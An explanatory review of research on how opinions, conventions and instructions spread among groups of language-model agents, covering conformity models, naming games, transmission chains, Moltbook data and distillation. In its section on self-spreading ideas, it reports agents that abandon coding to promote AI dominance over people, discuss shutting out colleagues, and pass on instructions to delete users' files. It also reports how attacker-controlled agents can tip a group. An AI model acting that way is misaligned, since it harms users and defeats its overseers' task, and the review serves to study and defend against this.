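The variable m is the number of agents that hold the first opinion minus the number that hold the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and +1 or −1 when everyone agrees. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and at very high values it always sides with the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to point the same way as each other. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, because it sometimes went against a small majority.

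For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, although the same models could count items in long lists about as well as in short ones. The largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits. The results for the biggest groups come from very few runs, with only one for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents.

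A group of agents that is too large to agree may still split into smaller groups that each agree. In one experiment, 150 Llama 3 70B agents made choices for a while and were then separated according to the side they had ended up on. This process was repeated with each new group until the groups were small enough to stay in agreement.

The paper compares these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison isn't very informative, because the agents didn't have to maintain relationships. They only had to read a list and pick a letter, and 1,000 people with the same list might also be able to do that.

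### How a small lead becomes unanimity

Suppose 50 agents are evenly split and their model has a majority force of 2. The first few choices are close to coin tosses, so one opinion soon gains a small lead by luck. The formula then gives the probability that the next agent will choose the leading opinion.

| Agents that hold the leading opinion | Share of the group | Chance that the next agent chooses it |
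|---|---|---|
| 28 | 56% | 62% |
| 31 | 62% | 72% |
| 36 | 72% | 85% |
| 43 | 86% | 95% |
| 48 | 96% | 98% |

At every size in the table, the chance of choosing the leading opinion is higher than the share of agents that already hold it. Each new choice therefore tends to increase the lead, which makes the next agent more likely to follow. The agents haven't found an argument for the winning opinion, and if the first few had chosen the other opinion, the group would have settled on that one.

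With a weaker force, the lead doesn't grow. At β = 1, if 56% of agents hold the leading opinion, the next agent has a 56% chance of choosing it, so the lead stays about the same on average. When β is below 1, the group drifts back toward an even split.

A force above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily unanimity, because agents still occasionally pick the other side. To reach unanimity, the last few dissenters must happen to switch at the same moment, which is less likely in a large group. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that the force must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger force, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows. The limit on group size is where the actual force equals the required force.

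### Majorities that are wrong

These experiments had no wrong answer. The same research group at the University of Konstanz then adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, in which people judged the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Asch's participants conformed about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer.

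*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Konstanz researchers gave models three simple visual tasks, such as choosing which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right when they answered alone. When the prompt added that other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too. They conformed more often when the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than when it described them as children or chatbots. A model may therefore give less weight to a peer it knows is another model.

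Other models rarely conform. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B followed a unanimous wrong majority in fewer than 1% of trials. The larger open-weight model gpt-oss-120B didn't conform either until the prompt named Asch's experiment. It then began to behave like Asch's participants, perhaps because it was reproducing the famous result from its training data. If a model recognises a test, its results may therefore be a poor guide to how it would respond to a majority in ordinary use.

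### Groups stuck against their own leaning

Most real choices aren't between two meaningless letters, and a model will usually lean one way before it sees what anyone else thinks. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the list experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects such as social justice and environmental policy. They added a term for the model's leaning to the formula:

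P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The number h is positive if the model leans toward the first opinion and negative if it leans toward the second. When most of the group holds the opinion the model is biased against, the majority force and the model's bias pull an agent in opposite directions.

Suppose the majority force is 2 and 95% of a group holds the second opinion, so m is −0.9. If the model leans slightly toward the first opinion (h = 0.2), an agent has only a 6% chance of choosing it. The group will stay with the second opinion for a long time, even though it would have settled on the first from an even split. With a much stronger leaning (h = 1), the chance rises to 60% and the second opinion soon loses its majority.

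In groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, the starting split affected the final view on one subject but not on another. When the agents were evenly split on whether gender should depend on self-identification or biological sex, the group always settled on self-identification. When 35 agents started out favoring biological sex, some runs ended with the group settling on that view, and when 45 did, almost all runs ended that way. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, the group always settled on renewable energy, however few agents supported it at first. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B settled on gender self-identification from every starting split, so the result depends on the model as well as the subject.

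The researchers estimate that groups can get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. To test the prediction, they started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion that the model leans against. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would keep that opinion and for which they would return to the other one.

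The paper calls these stuck groups "misaligned" because they settle on the opposite of what they would have chosen from an even split. This is a narrower finding than Dolan's reference to unsafe values suggests. How to classify gender is a contested political question, so a group that changes sides on it hasn't obviously become less safe. The researchers also created the opposing majorities themselves. Still, the results show that testing one copy of a model isn't enough to predict what 50 copies will settle on, because the outcome also depends on how the group's views are split at the start.

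### Agreeing on a name

Agents in a working system rarely see everyone's opinions, and more often each deals with a few others at a time. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* with a naming game, in which randomly chosen pairs of agents try to pick the same name.

Most populations had 24 agents and ten possible names, each a single letter. In each interaction, two agents each chose a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's context contained its last five interactions, including what its partners had chosen and whether the choices had matched. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, so an agent had a reason to match its current partner but none to help everyone agree.

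The agents still settled on one name. At first, most pairs failed to match, and several names were about equally common. Then one name became more common, agents that used it succeeded more often, and it spread through the population. Three of the four models tested, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a shared name by the 15th round, while the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed in a similar number of rounds. De Marzo told Dolan that one would expect rewards to make coordination easier, which may partly explain why population size mattered less here than in the list experiments.

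Memory also affects whether groups agree. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, ran a similar game with groups of ten. In 45 runs where agents had no record of past interactions, no group ended in agreement. With a record of three or ten interactions, every group agreed at some point, but the agreement didn't always last. Qwen2.5-14B groups reached agreement in all 18 runs but still agreed at the end in only six. De Marzo's agents could agree without memory because the list showed them the state of the whole group.

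Who talks to whom can also keep a group divided. In one version of their experiment with four different models, Saab and Abdallah paired only agents that already had similar preferences. Among runs with memory, 17% ended in agreement, compared with 62% when the same number of conversations took place between random partners. Part of the difference arose because the similarity rule left some agents without a partner for long periods. The GPT-4.1 agents in the electric-car study stayed more divided when they chose whom to listen to, and they may have isolated themselves in much the same way.

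### A bias that single agents don't show

Ashery and colleagues found that some of the ten names in the naming game won far more often than others, whereas equally good names should each win about equally often. The favourites also differed between models. The order of the names can't explain these differences, since the researchers shuffled the list for every agent in every interaction.

Some of the bias was already present in individual agents. When the whole alphabet was available, populations always settled on "A", because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it as their first choice. But with the ten-name list, which didn't include "A", the first choices of Llama 2 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no statistically significant preference, yet their populations still favoured certain names. The same happened when the only options were "Q" and "M".

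The researchers say the bias arises during the game, as agents respond to different histories of success and failure. For example, suppose an agent that has just failed with "M" usually switches to "Q", but one that has just failed with "Q" is more likely to try it again. Neither habit would affect an agent's first choice, when it has no history, but over hundreds of interactions the population would drift toward "Q".

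"No individual bias" therefore means no detectable bias in agents that haven't yet played. In this example, each agent has a bias, but only in how it reacts to certain memories. The test could also have missed a small initial preference. In one case it gave P = 0.116, which is weak evidence that the agents had no preference. The researchers' theoretical model shows that an initial bias toward one of two names quickly decides the outcome for the whole population.

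A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a group's size can determine which view it settles on. It reports that interaction can magnify agents' individual biases, create new ones or overturn the preferences that agents have alone, and that these effects don't grow steadily with the number of agents. According to a summary by Quadir of City St George's, University of London, two populations with the same model and task can reach opposite outcomes only because one is larger. A developer who tests a system with five agents may therefore not learn how 50 would behave.

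### Committed minorities

A shared name is stable because any agent that abandons it will usually fail to match its partner. To see whether a minority could still replace it, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always gave a different name. These agents got the rest of the population to adopt their name. When an ordinary agent meets one of them, it adds a failure of the old name and an example of the new one to its short memory. After enough such meetings, the new name seems more likely to produce a match.

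In theoretical models, a committed group has to make up between 10% and 40% of a population to overturn an established convention. In an experiment with people, the threshold was 25%. Outside the laboratory, estimates range from 0.3% for some changes in language and behaviour to 30% or 40% for the role of women in company leadership.

In the list experiments on opposing opinions, De Marzo and colleagues tested what happens after the committed agents leave. They added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents that favoured self-identification. The ordinary agents adopted the opposing opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the 35. None of them remembered the committed agents, but each could still see a list in which most of the others held the new opinion. On energy, the group returned to favouring renewable sources once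 the committed supporters of non-renewable sources were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

In this example, an attacker would need to control 35 of the 85 agents, or 41%, though only for a while. That is a large share, even though "small numbers" of adversarial agents can tip a group, according to the paper's abstract. An attacker should need fewer agents in groups with a weaker leaning or a weaker majority force.

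### Whose name wins in a mixed group

Agents that run on the same model have the same habits, but when a system mixes models, one model may have more influence than the others. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) with a naming game for 24 agents. In the Claude version, eight agents ran on Opus 5, eight on Sonnet 5 and eight on Haiku 4.5. The researchers filled each agent's 20-name memory with a meaningless string assigned to its model, such as "fmhja" for Opus. In each interaction, one agent said a name and another replaced the oldest entry in its memory with that name. Agents got no reward for agreeing.

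In all seven model families tested, the strongest model's name won most often and the weakest model's least often. When only two models from a family took part, the stronger one's name won 67% of the time for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. The results were much closer among three models of similar size from different families, whose names won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time.

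This happens because models use their memories differently. Suppose 12 of the 20 names in an agent's memory are "fmhja". One model might say "fmhja" about 60% of the time, in proportion to its memory, while another says it 90% of the time. The second model amplifies the majority in its memory. Because that memory starts full of its own name, the model keeps repeating that name while the other agents' memories fill with it.

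Minegishi and colleagues call the strength of this habit w and describe the spread of each name with

growth rate of name k = w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²

where x_k is the name's current share of what the agents say, w_k is the strength of the model that introduced it, and the sum covers all the names. A name spreads if its share multiplied by its strength is above the average for the group. The estimated strengths for the large, medium and small Gemma 4 models were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each name has a third of the total, the large model's name initially grows by 13% in the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory, the medium model's grows by 5%, and the small model's shrinks by 18%. The large model's advantage then increases with its share. Chance still plays a part, but its name won 78% of the Gemma runs.

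This result fits with the finding that more capable models more closely follow the majority in their context, since here the context began with 20 copies of their own name. It also helps explain why larger models weren't reliably more persuasive in exchanges of single messages. In the naming game, a model gains influence by being consistent over many interactions, not by making a better case. A large model that joins a group with an empty memory, after a name has taken hold, might follow that name more reliably than any other member.

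### Social pressure and temperature

Groups that discuss real questions have more information than names and counts. In *Physics of Agents*, groups of 32 agents exchanged short arguments for eight rounds. The study covers more than 10,000 such groups, most of them running on one of four small models. The questions were 40 mathematics problems and 20 political statements. Agents knew only the two possible answers to each problem and had to answer without working it out. Each agent received messages in two lists, one from sources it tended to agree with and one from sources it tended to disagree with. It saw only the latest messages and had no memory of earlier rounds.

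The researchers' model assumes that agents tend to move toward opinions that put them under less pressure. An agent is under social pressure when it disagrees with a friendly source or agrees with an unfriendly one. It is under personal pressure when its opinion doesn't suit its persona. Adding up the pressure on everyone gives the group's "energy":

E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j − Σ g_i s_i

Here s_i is agent i's opinion, either +1 or −1, and g_i is that agent's own leaning. J_ij is +1 if agents i and j are friendly, −1 if they are unfriendly and 0 if they don't communicate. Two friendly agents lower the energy by 1 if they agree and raise it by 1 if they disagree. The factor of ½ corrects for the sum counting every pair twice.

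Agents don't always move to lower pressure, because their answers are partly random. The chance that agent i chooses +1 in the next round is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h_i/T)), where h_i = β Σ J_ij s_j + g_i

The temperature T sets how random an agent's choice is. If three friendly sources and one unfriendly source all support a policy, the friendly sources add 3 and the unfriendly one subtracts 1, for a total of 2. With β = 0.5 and a slight leaning against the policy of g = −0.4, h is 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.6. The agent then supports the policy with a probability of 95% at a temperature of 0.2, 65% at 1 and 57% at 2. If every tie is friendly and no agent has a leaning, the probability follows the same S-shaped curve as in the experiments with two letters.

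Each group has a critical temperature. Above it, randomness breaks up any agreement before it can spread, and below it, agents that agree keep one another from changing their views. The researchers fitted the formula to the agents' behaviour and found that groups on all four models were below the critical temperature. This fits their observation that agents usually began with weak opinions and became more decided over the eight rounds.

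The simple formula, with one β for all relationships, predicted some models' answers hardly better than chance. Its predictions were much better when friendly and unfriendly ties could have different strengths. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, the fitted values imply that agents moved slightly toward even the sources they were supposed to disagree with, though friendly sources always had a stronger pull. Because so little pushed agents apart, groups tended to move toward consensus rather than split into two opposing camps.

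The improved formula predicted an agent's next opinion with an accuracy of 75% to 86%, on a measure that gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't. Assuming that no agent changes its mind would score 50%. Given only the group's initial opinions, the formula predicted all eight rounds with an accuracy of 61% to 77%. It isn't always much better than a simpler formula that ignores who is connected to whom. On mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler formula scored 60.5% on new networks, compared with 60.8% for the full one. Some outcomes are also hard to predict in principle, because groups with the same personas, network and question often developed differently when the researchers ran them again.

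Discussion helped on mathematics problems. For all four models, groups moved from a wrong majority to the right answer more often than the reverse, and agents with the right answer influenced their friendly peers more than agents with a wrong answer did. The researchers had selected problems on which the agents' answers varied, which left unusual room for improvement. Agents that could work through a problem might also gain less from hearing one another's hunches.

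Three of the four models moved to the right on political statements. The table shows the share of groups whose average opinion leaned right, and the share that changed sides.

| Model | Leaned right before discussion | Leaned right after | Moved left to right | Moved right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
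| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | Slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

Coppolillo and colleagues found the opposite in like-minded pairs, where conservative agents often became liberal.

Agreement was the left-leaning answer to six of the statements in this analysis and the right-leaning answer to the other six, so a habit of agreeing with everything doesn't explain the rightward drift. Repeating the question doesn't explain it either, because the agents had no memory and without messages would have kept giving the same mix of answers as at the start. But with only 12 statements, a handful could account for much of the movement. Groups can also drift toward an answer regardless of what it means. On the mathematics problems, where A and B were correct equally often, the share of Llama answers for one option fell from 39% to 16%.

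### Whether models follow others more than people do

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared how readily people and models follow a majority. The choices had no correct answer, so this is the most direct evidence about preferences in groups. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash the questions from two surveys, each completed by nearly 300 Americans. For each person, they prompted a model with that person's age, gender, education and income, as well as political orientation in the policy survey.

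The policy survey was about capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Each question offered three policies and the option to support none. The policies differed in cost, starting date, distance from homes, the organisation that endorsed them and a few other features. One feature was the percentage of the participant's friends who supported the policy. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

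For people, friends' support accounted for 12.8% of the total importance and ranked sixth of seven features. It ranked first for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 51.4%, and second for Gemini, at 32.4%. The other features ranked in much the same order for the models as for people.

In the second survey, participants chose between messaging apps, and the share of friends who already used an app was the most important feature for both people and models. This makes sense for an app, which is of little use if none of your friends have it, but a carbon policy works equally well whatever your friends think of it. People seem to have treated the two cases differently, while the models gave friends a large role in both.

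The researchers also estimated each participant's threshold, the share of friends who must support an option before the participant does too. In a simple version, an option's appeal is a + bs, where s is the share of friends who support it, b is the weight given to friends and a is the appeal of everything else about the option. If the alternative has an appeal of zero, the participant will switch when s exceeds −a/b. If a is −1, the threshold is 50% for a person with b = 2 and 25% for a model with b = 4. The models' thresholds were generally lower than people's.

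Lower thresholds let a choice spread further. In simulated networks, 1% of members, picked at random, started with a choice. When 20% of members were GPT agents, energy policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in networks of people alone, and messaging apps gained 2.22 times as many users. These figures were calculated from the survey results, not from observing people and agents influence one another.

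Both models are now old. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. Importance is a share of a total, so friends will seem to matter more to a model if it gives less weight to costs it will never have to pay. The friends were also imaginary for both people and models. A person who reads that 76% of their friends support a policy may doubt it or think of friends who wouldn't, but a model has only the number in the prompt.

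## How ideas pass from agent to agent and survive in memory

In most of the group experiments, agents kept hearing from the same peers, who could reinforce a view that had begun to fade. Many working agents instead meet briefly, finish a job and lose their context. An idea can still spread among these agents, but at each hop from one agent to the next, the receiving agent has to take up the idea, keep it after losing its context (usually in a memory file) and then raise it with another agent.

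### How many contacts an idea needs

Suppose an agent that carries an idea has a probability p of turning each new agent it meets into another carrier. If it meets n new agents, it creates n × p new carriers on average. If they all do the same, the expected number of new carriers at hop h is

(n × p)^h

The number of new carriers grows with each hop if n × p is greater than 1, so each carrier must meet more than 1/p new agents, or more than five if p is 0.2. With ten contacts each, one carrier leads on average to two new ones at the first hop and 1,024 at the tenth. With four contacts each, the expected number at the tenth hop is only 0.11, so the idea has probably died out.

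The value of p is the probability that all three requirements are met. If half of new agents take up the idea, half of those keep it, and 80% of the agents that keep it raise it with the next agent, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. A developer could therefore stop the spread by making any one of the three less likely. The rule is approximate, because p can change as the idea changes, and carriers in a small network soon run out of new agents to meet.

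### What survives retelling

The simplest chains work like the children's game of telephone. The researchers instruct every agent to pass the material on, so these chains don't test whether an agent would do so without being told to. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, for three steps in all. The stories came from five earlier experiments with people.

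ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of content that people had kept, including bad news, threats, social information, details that fit gender stereotypes, and biologically strange events such as hairs turning into spiders. It also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. For instance, it turned a man who takes an old woman's bag into a thief. Most of the change came in the first summary. The researchers think the model learned these preferences from text that people had written and passed on.

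Longer chains show where a text ends up. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains on six models and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. For each property, they fitted a line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is close to 0, texts end up with similar values of a property, such as toxicity or length, whatever their starting values. The values stay the same if I is 0 and s is 1. Texts converged more strongly when agents had open-ended instructions, such as continuing a text, than when they had to rephrase it without changing its meaning. Convergence was also stronger for toxicity than for length.

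In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) extended the chains to 100 steps, using Gemini 3 Flash at every step. Each agent received a text and an instruction to share its important parts with the next agent. The table shows averages over 100 runs for each text.

| Text | Measure | Start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article about library repairs | Details kept, out of 26 | 26 | 8.8 |
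| The same article | Length in words | 195 | About 50 |
| Essay on data privacy | Viewpoints kept, out of three | 3 | 0.9 |
| Ten texts on artificial sweeteners | Gap between the most and least assertive, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Excited post about a new job | Emotional intensity, from 1 to 7 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

Most of the article's lost details disappeared within 20 steps. The city's name survived in every run, but hedges, such as the warning that costs were "likely to increase", were among the first details to disappear. If a claim survives without its hedge, later agents receive a more confident version than the original author wrote.

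However, the article contained only two hedges, and certainty didn't always increase in the texts on sweeteners. The cautious texts became more assertive and the overconfident ones less so, until all ten were close to 4.4. A chain therefore seems to move a claim toward the model's usual level of confidence, whatever the evidence for it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested texts about housing policy and a controversial campus speaker that contained four arguments, two for and two against. They used earlier research with people to class the arguments as strong or weak. Strong arguments kept 25% of their key terms along the chain, compared with 14% for weak ones. Arguments for and against survived about equally well, so neither political side had a clear advantage on these two topics.

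A summary can keep a negative event and describe it calmly, so the muted emotions need not conflict with ChatGPT's preference for bad news. The studies also used different models and instructions. Both instructions invited agents to leave things out, so the studies are better evidence of what models drop first than of how much they would drop in ordinary use.

### Causes that spread through a team

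Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that spread even though most agents had no instruction to pass them on. In their coding experiment, one of six agents tried to interest the others in a cause. The causes were whale welfare, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country over others and the dominance of AI over people.

At the end, a judge model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as a convert only if its file scored 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the cause. This is a stricter test than whether an agent agrees in conversation.

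The harmless causes spread to some extent on every model tested. Support for AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. More capable models may resist harmful causes better, but the models also differ in other ways.

When the first agent could contact only one colleague, who then had to pass the cause on to the rest, few agents adopted it. Much of the spread in the fully connected teams had come directly from the first agent rather than from its converts, so the results from those teams provide little evidence about whether a cause could keep spreading through a large network.

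A cause that did spread could disrupt the team's work. In one Gemini team, agents stopped coding and worked toward AI dominance instead. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but agents in the Gemini teams often discussed converting or shutting out colleagues who hadn't adopted a harmful cause. Some of these discussions were between agents that had both started without the cause.

### Chains of up to ten hops

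To test longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs, one a carrier and the other new to the idea. Each agent had ten turns, after which the software cleared both agents' contexts and left only their files. New carriers then met other agents new to the idea, for up to ten hops. The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and estimated p from the share that produced a new carrier.

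They found that an idea can keep spreading after most of its content has gone. They asked agents carrying the idea questions related to the original cause and scored the answers from 0 (no sign of it) to 2 (clear support). In some chains the scores fell with each hop, while the rate of spread stayed about the same. In one chain, a claim about American dominance turned into a note about the type of computer system the agents were running on. In another, a position on AI rights faded until only the habit of acknowledging other agents remained.

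Ideas often lost content as they passed from agent to agent, partly because agents retold them in their own words. Each new agent also already had a SOUL.md file, which the software loaded into its system prompt, and agents often merged the idea with the file's existing text instead of replacing that text. Some causes kept most of their content over ten hops, but many didn't. No harmful cause spread on Claude Haiku 4.5.

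In further experiments, the idea was an instruction, such as to create a file with an advertisement or to delete a user's files. Such instructions could spread on Haiku even when the action was harmful. Which of the three requirements failed depended on where the carrier had stored the idea.

| Where the carrier kept the idea | Share of meetings | New agent became a carrier | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent didn't adopt it |
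|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

By the 1/p rule, a carrier with the idea in SOUL.md would need to meet two new agents for the idea to grow, compared with six for a carrier with it in another file. Carriers that kept the idea in another file often overlooked or dismissed that file when they started a new session. Some of the difference may also be because agents that kept the idea out of SOUL.md were less receptive to it from the start.

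Susceptibility also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread these instructions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, although it had resisted the dominance of AI in the coding teams. So a model that resists one kind of idea may still pass on another.

The idea's spread also depended on the agents' circumstances. Agents with a coding task spread it less, mainly because carriers focused on the work and didn't mention it. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were more susceptible to the idea than those with the standard version. Telling agents that they were meeting through a social network made them more suspicious and reduced the spread considerably.

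### A warning that stops the spread

The most effective protection was a short paragraph in the system prompt that warned agents about self-spreading ideas and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. With this warning, the instructions stopped spreading completely. Some warned agents persuaded the agent carrying the idea to remove it from its own files.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested more than 150 new versions of the instructions on Haiku agents that had the warning. None got past the first hop. The few agents that agreed to carry out the action still refused to pass the instruction on.

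The warning works so well partly because it tells agents to look for explicit requests to pass an idea on, and these ideas needed such requests to spread. It probably wouldn't prevent less obvious kinds of influence, such as when an agent softens its view of electric cars after reading its peers' arguments, because those arguments don't include a request to pass anything on.

The researchers call the risk from self-spreading ideas real but currently limited. An idea that spreads on one model often fails on another, and simple defences work. An attacker may also have easier options. On a social network where any agent can read any post, for example, flooding the site with posts would be simpler than relying on agents to pass a message along. The risk would be greater in a company where an attacker can reach an agent with special permissions only through several others. The experiments' artificial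 setup could have helped the ideas spread, since most agents had little else in their context and could edit part of their own system prompt.

### Preferences passed through evaluation

An agent could also pass on a preference without stating it, by judging another agent's work. If a reviewer always favours step-by-step answers, the agent it reviews may start to write more of them, and may later favour them when it reviews another agent.

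In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) tried to measure this with three agents running on the same DeepSeek model. Liu instructed agent A to prefer structured answers when judging and agent C to prefer answers based on evidence, and gave agent B neutral instructions. Each agent could answer a task in five ways, such as step by step or by analogy, and a set of weights determined how often it used each one.

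In each of 20 rounds, an agent wrote two answers and a judge chose the better one. The software then raised the winning approach's weight by 8%, lowered the losing one's by 4%, and rescaled all five weights to add up to 1. The agent's "preference" in this study is therefore a list of numbers that the software keeps, rather than a preference stated in the model's output.

Liu calculated a judge's influence as

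γ = |w_after − w_before| / |w_before|

where w is the list of five weights and the bars stand for its length as a vector. The table shows the average results.

| Judge | Influence on A | Influence on B | Influence on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (structure) | – | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| B (neutral) | 0.208 | – | 0.211 |
| C (evidence) | 0.178 | 0.304 | – |

The largest value is C's influence on B, 0.304. To illustrate a change of about this size, suppose B's five weights all start at 0.2, so the list has a length of 0.447. If one weight rises to 0.32 and the other four fall to 0.17, the list moves by 0.134, and γ is 0.134 / 0.447 = 0.30.

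The formula measures how far the weights moved but not whether they moved toward the judge's preference. Random choices would also move them. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the average influence was 0.134 in one comparison, against 0.202 for real judges, and 0.169 in another, against 0.149. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the table is weak evidence that any preference passed from one agent to another.

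Liu also reports that preferences die out in a chain but grow when every agent judges every other. In the chain, A judged B, B judged C, and C judged A. Liu multiplies the three influence values from one run (0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191 = 0.0055) and interprets the product as the share of the original preference that survives. The average over four runs was 0.0126. But multiplying any three small numbers gives a very small one, and coin flips with an influence of 0.169 at each step would give 0.0048.

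When all the agents judged one another, their weights became slightly more concentrated on a few approaches. Entropy, which is highest when the weights are equal, fell by 0.9% to 1.6% in a single run. Agents A and C ended up favouring evidence, while B favoured breaking problems into parts, so the group didn't settle on one preference.

Liu tests for growth by checking whether the matrix's largest eigenvalue, its overall growth factor, is greater than 1. It was 1.39. But the matrix counts each agent's influence on itself as 1, so, as Liu acknowledges, the eigenvalue will exceed 1 if the agents influence one another at all. Without self-influence, it is 0.39. The rule for contacts gives a similar figure of about 0.4, because each agent judges two others with an influence of about 0.2 (2 × 0.2 = 0.4). Both figures are below 1, which suggests that a preference would fade in this group.

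A more promising result for developers is that when three judges voted on each pair of answers, their measured influence was on average 69% lower than a single judge's. Coin flips wouldn't produce this reduction, because a majority vote among coin flips is just as random as a single flip. A judge's preferences might still have a stronger effect when a developer uses its scores to train a model.

### What spreads on Moltbook

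Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook posts from before mid-March 2026 for self-spreading ideas and found about 2,000 attempts by some 400 accounts. In nearly every case, a few accounts wrote most of the related posts, and the activity ended soon after they stopped. The one partial exception, a mock religion called Crustafarianism, stayed active a little longer, but people who had heard of it may have told their agents to join in.

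Moods might spread between agents more easily than causes, since an agent can pick up a tone without deciding to promote anything. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a language model to label 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. The labels were correct for 84% of a sample of 300 that people checked.

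Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. The next table shows the tone of replies to each kind of post or comment.

| Original post or comment | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| Neutral | 17% | 56% | 27% |
| Positive | 11% | 44% | 45% |

Only 30% of replies to negative content were negative, but that was more than the 20% the researchers found when they shuffled the replies at random among the posts and comments. The difference could reflect the subject rather than one agent's tone changing another's, since a post about a security flaw will probably attract worried replies from agents that already tended to write about security that way.

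On Moltbook, negative replies became more frequent after negative content, and positive replies became less frequent. Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents neutralise negativity, but the shuffled data don't support this. Neutral replies are common on Moltbook, and 54% of replies to negative content were neutral in the shuffled data too.

Negativity also showed little sign of building up from one day to the next. The average tone of posts had a correlation of 0.55 with the tone of comments on the same day and 0.54 with the tone of comments on the following day. If moods took time to spread, the second figure should have been higher. Some carry-over is still possible, but gradual changes in what agents discuss could produce two similar correlations without it.

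Open hostility seems to spread even less. *MoltNet* (2026) found that most comments attacking another agent received no reply. The replies were mostly neutral, and few continued the conflict.

A few very active accounts may explain much of the negativity that did carry over to replies. When Ben chaabane and colleagues removed the most active 10% of agents, the share of negative replies to negative content fell from 30% to 23%, close to the 20% in the shuffled data.

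## How training on another model's output passes on its preferences

Views can also pass between models through training, which changes a model's weights. Developers often train one model on text that another wrote, and the first model can pick up the second's preferences even when the text never mentions them.

Distillation is training one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make cheaper versions of large models, and they often filter the teacher's output first to remove anything they don't want the student to learn. The student is normally an existing model that the developer fine-tunes, or trains further, on a comparatively small set of examples. At each point in the teacher's text, the student predicts what comes next, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choice more likely.

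In subliminal learning, a student model picks up its teacher's preference, such as a fondness for whales, from text that has no visible connection with whales. It would be less surprising if the student picked up the fondness from text in which the teacher wrote fondly about whales.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

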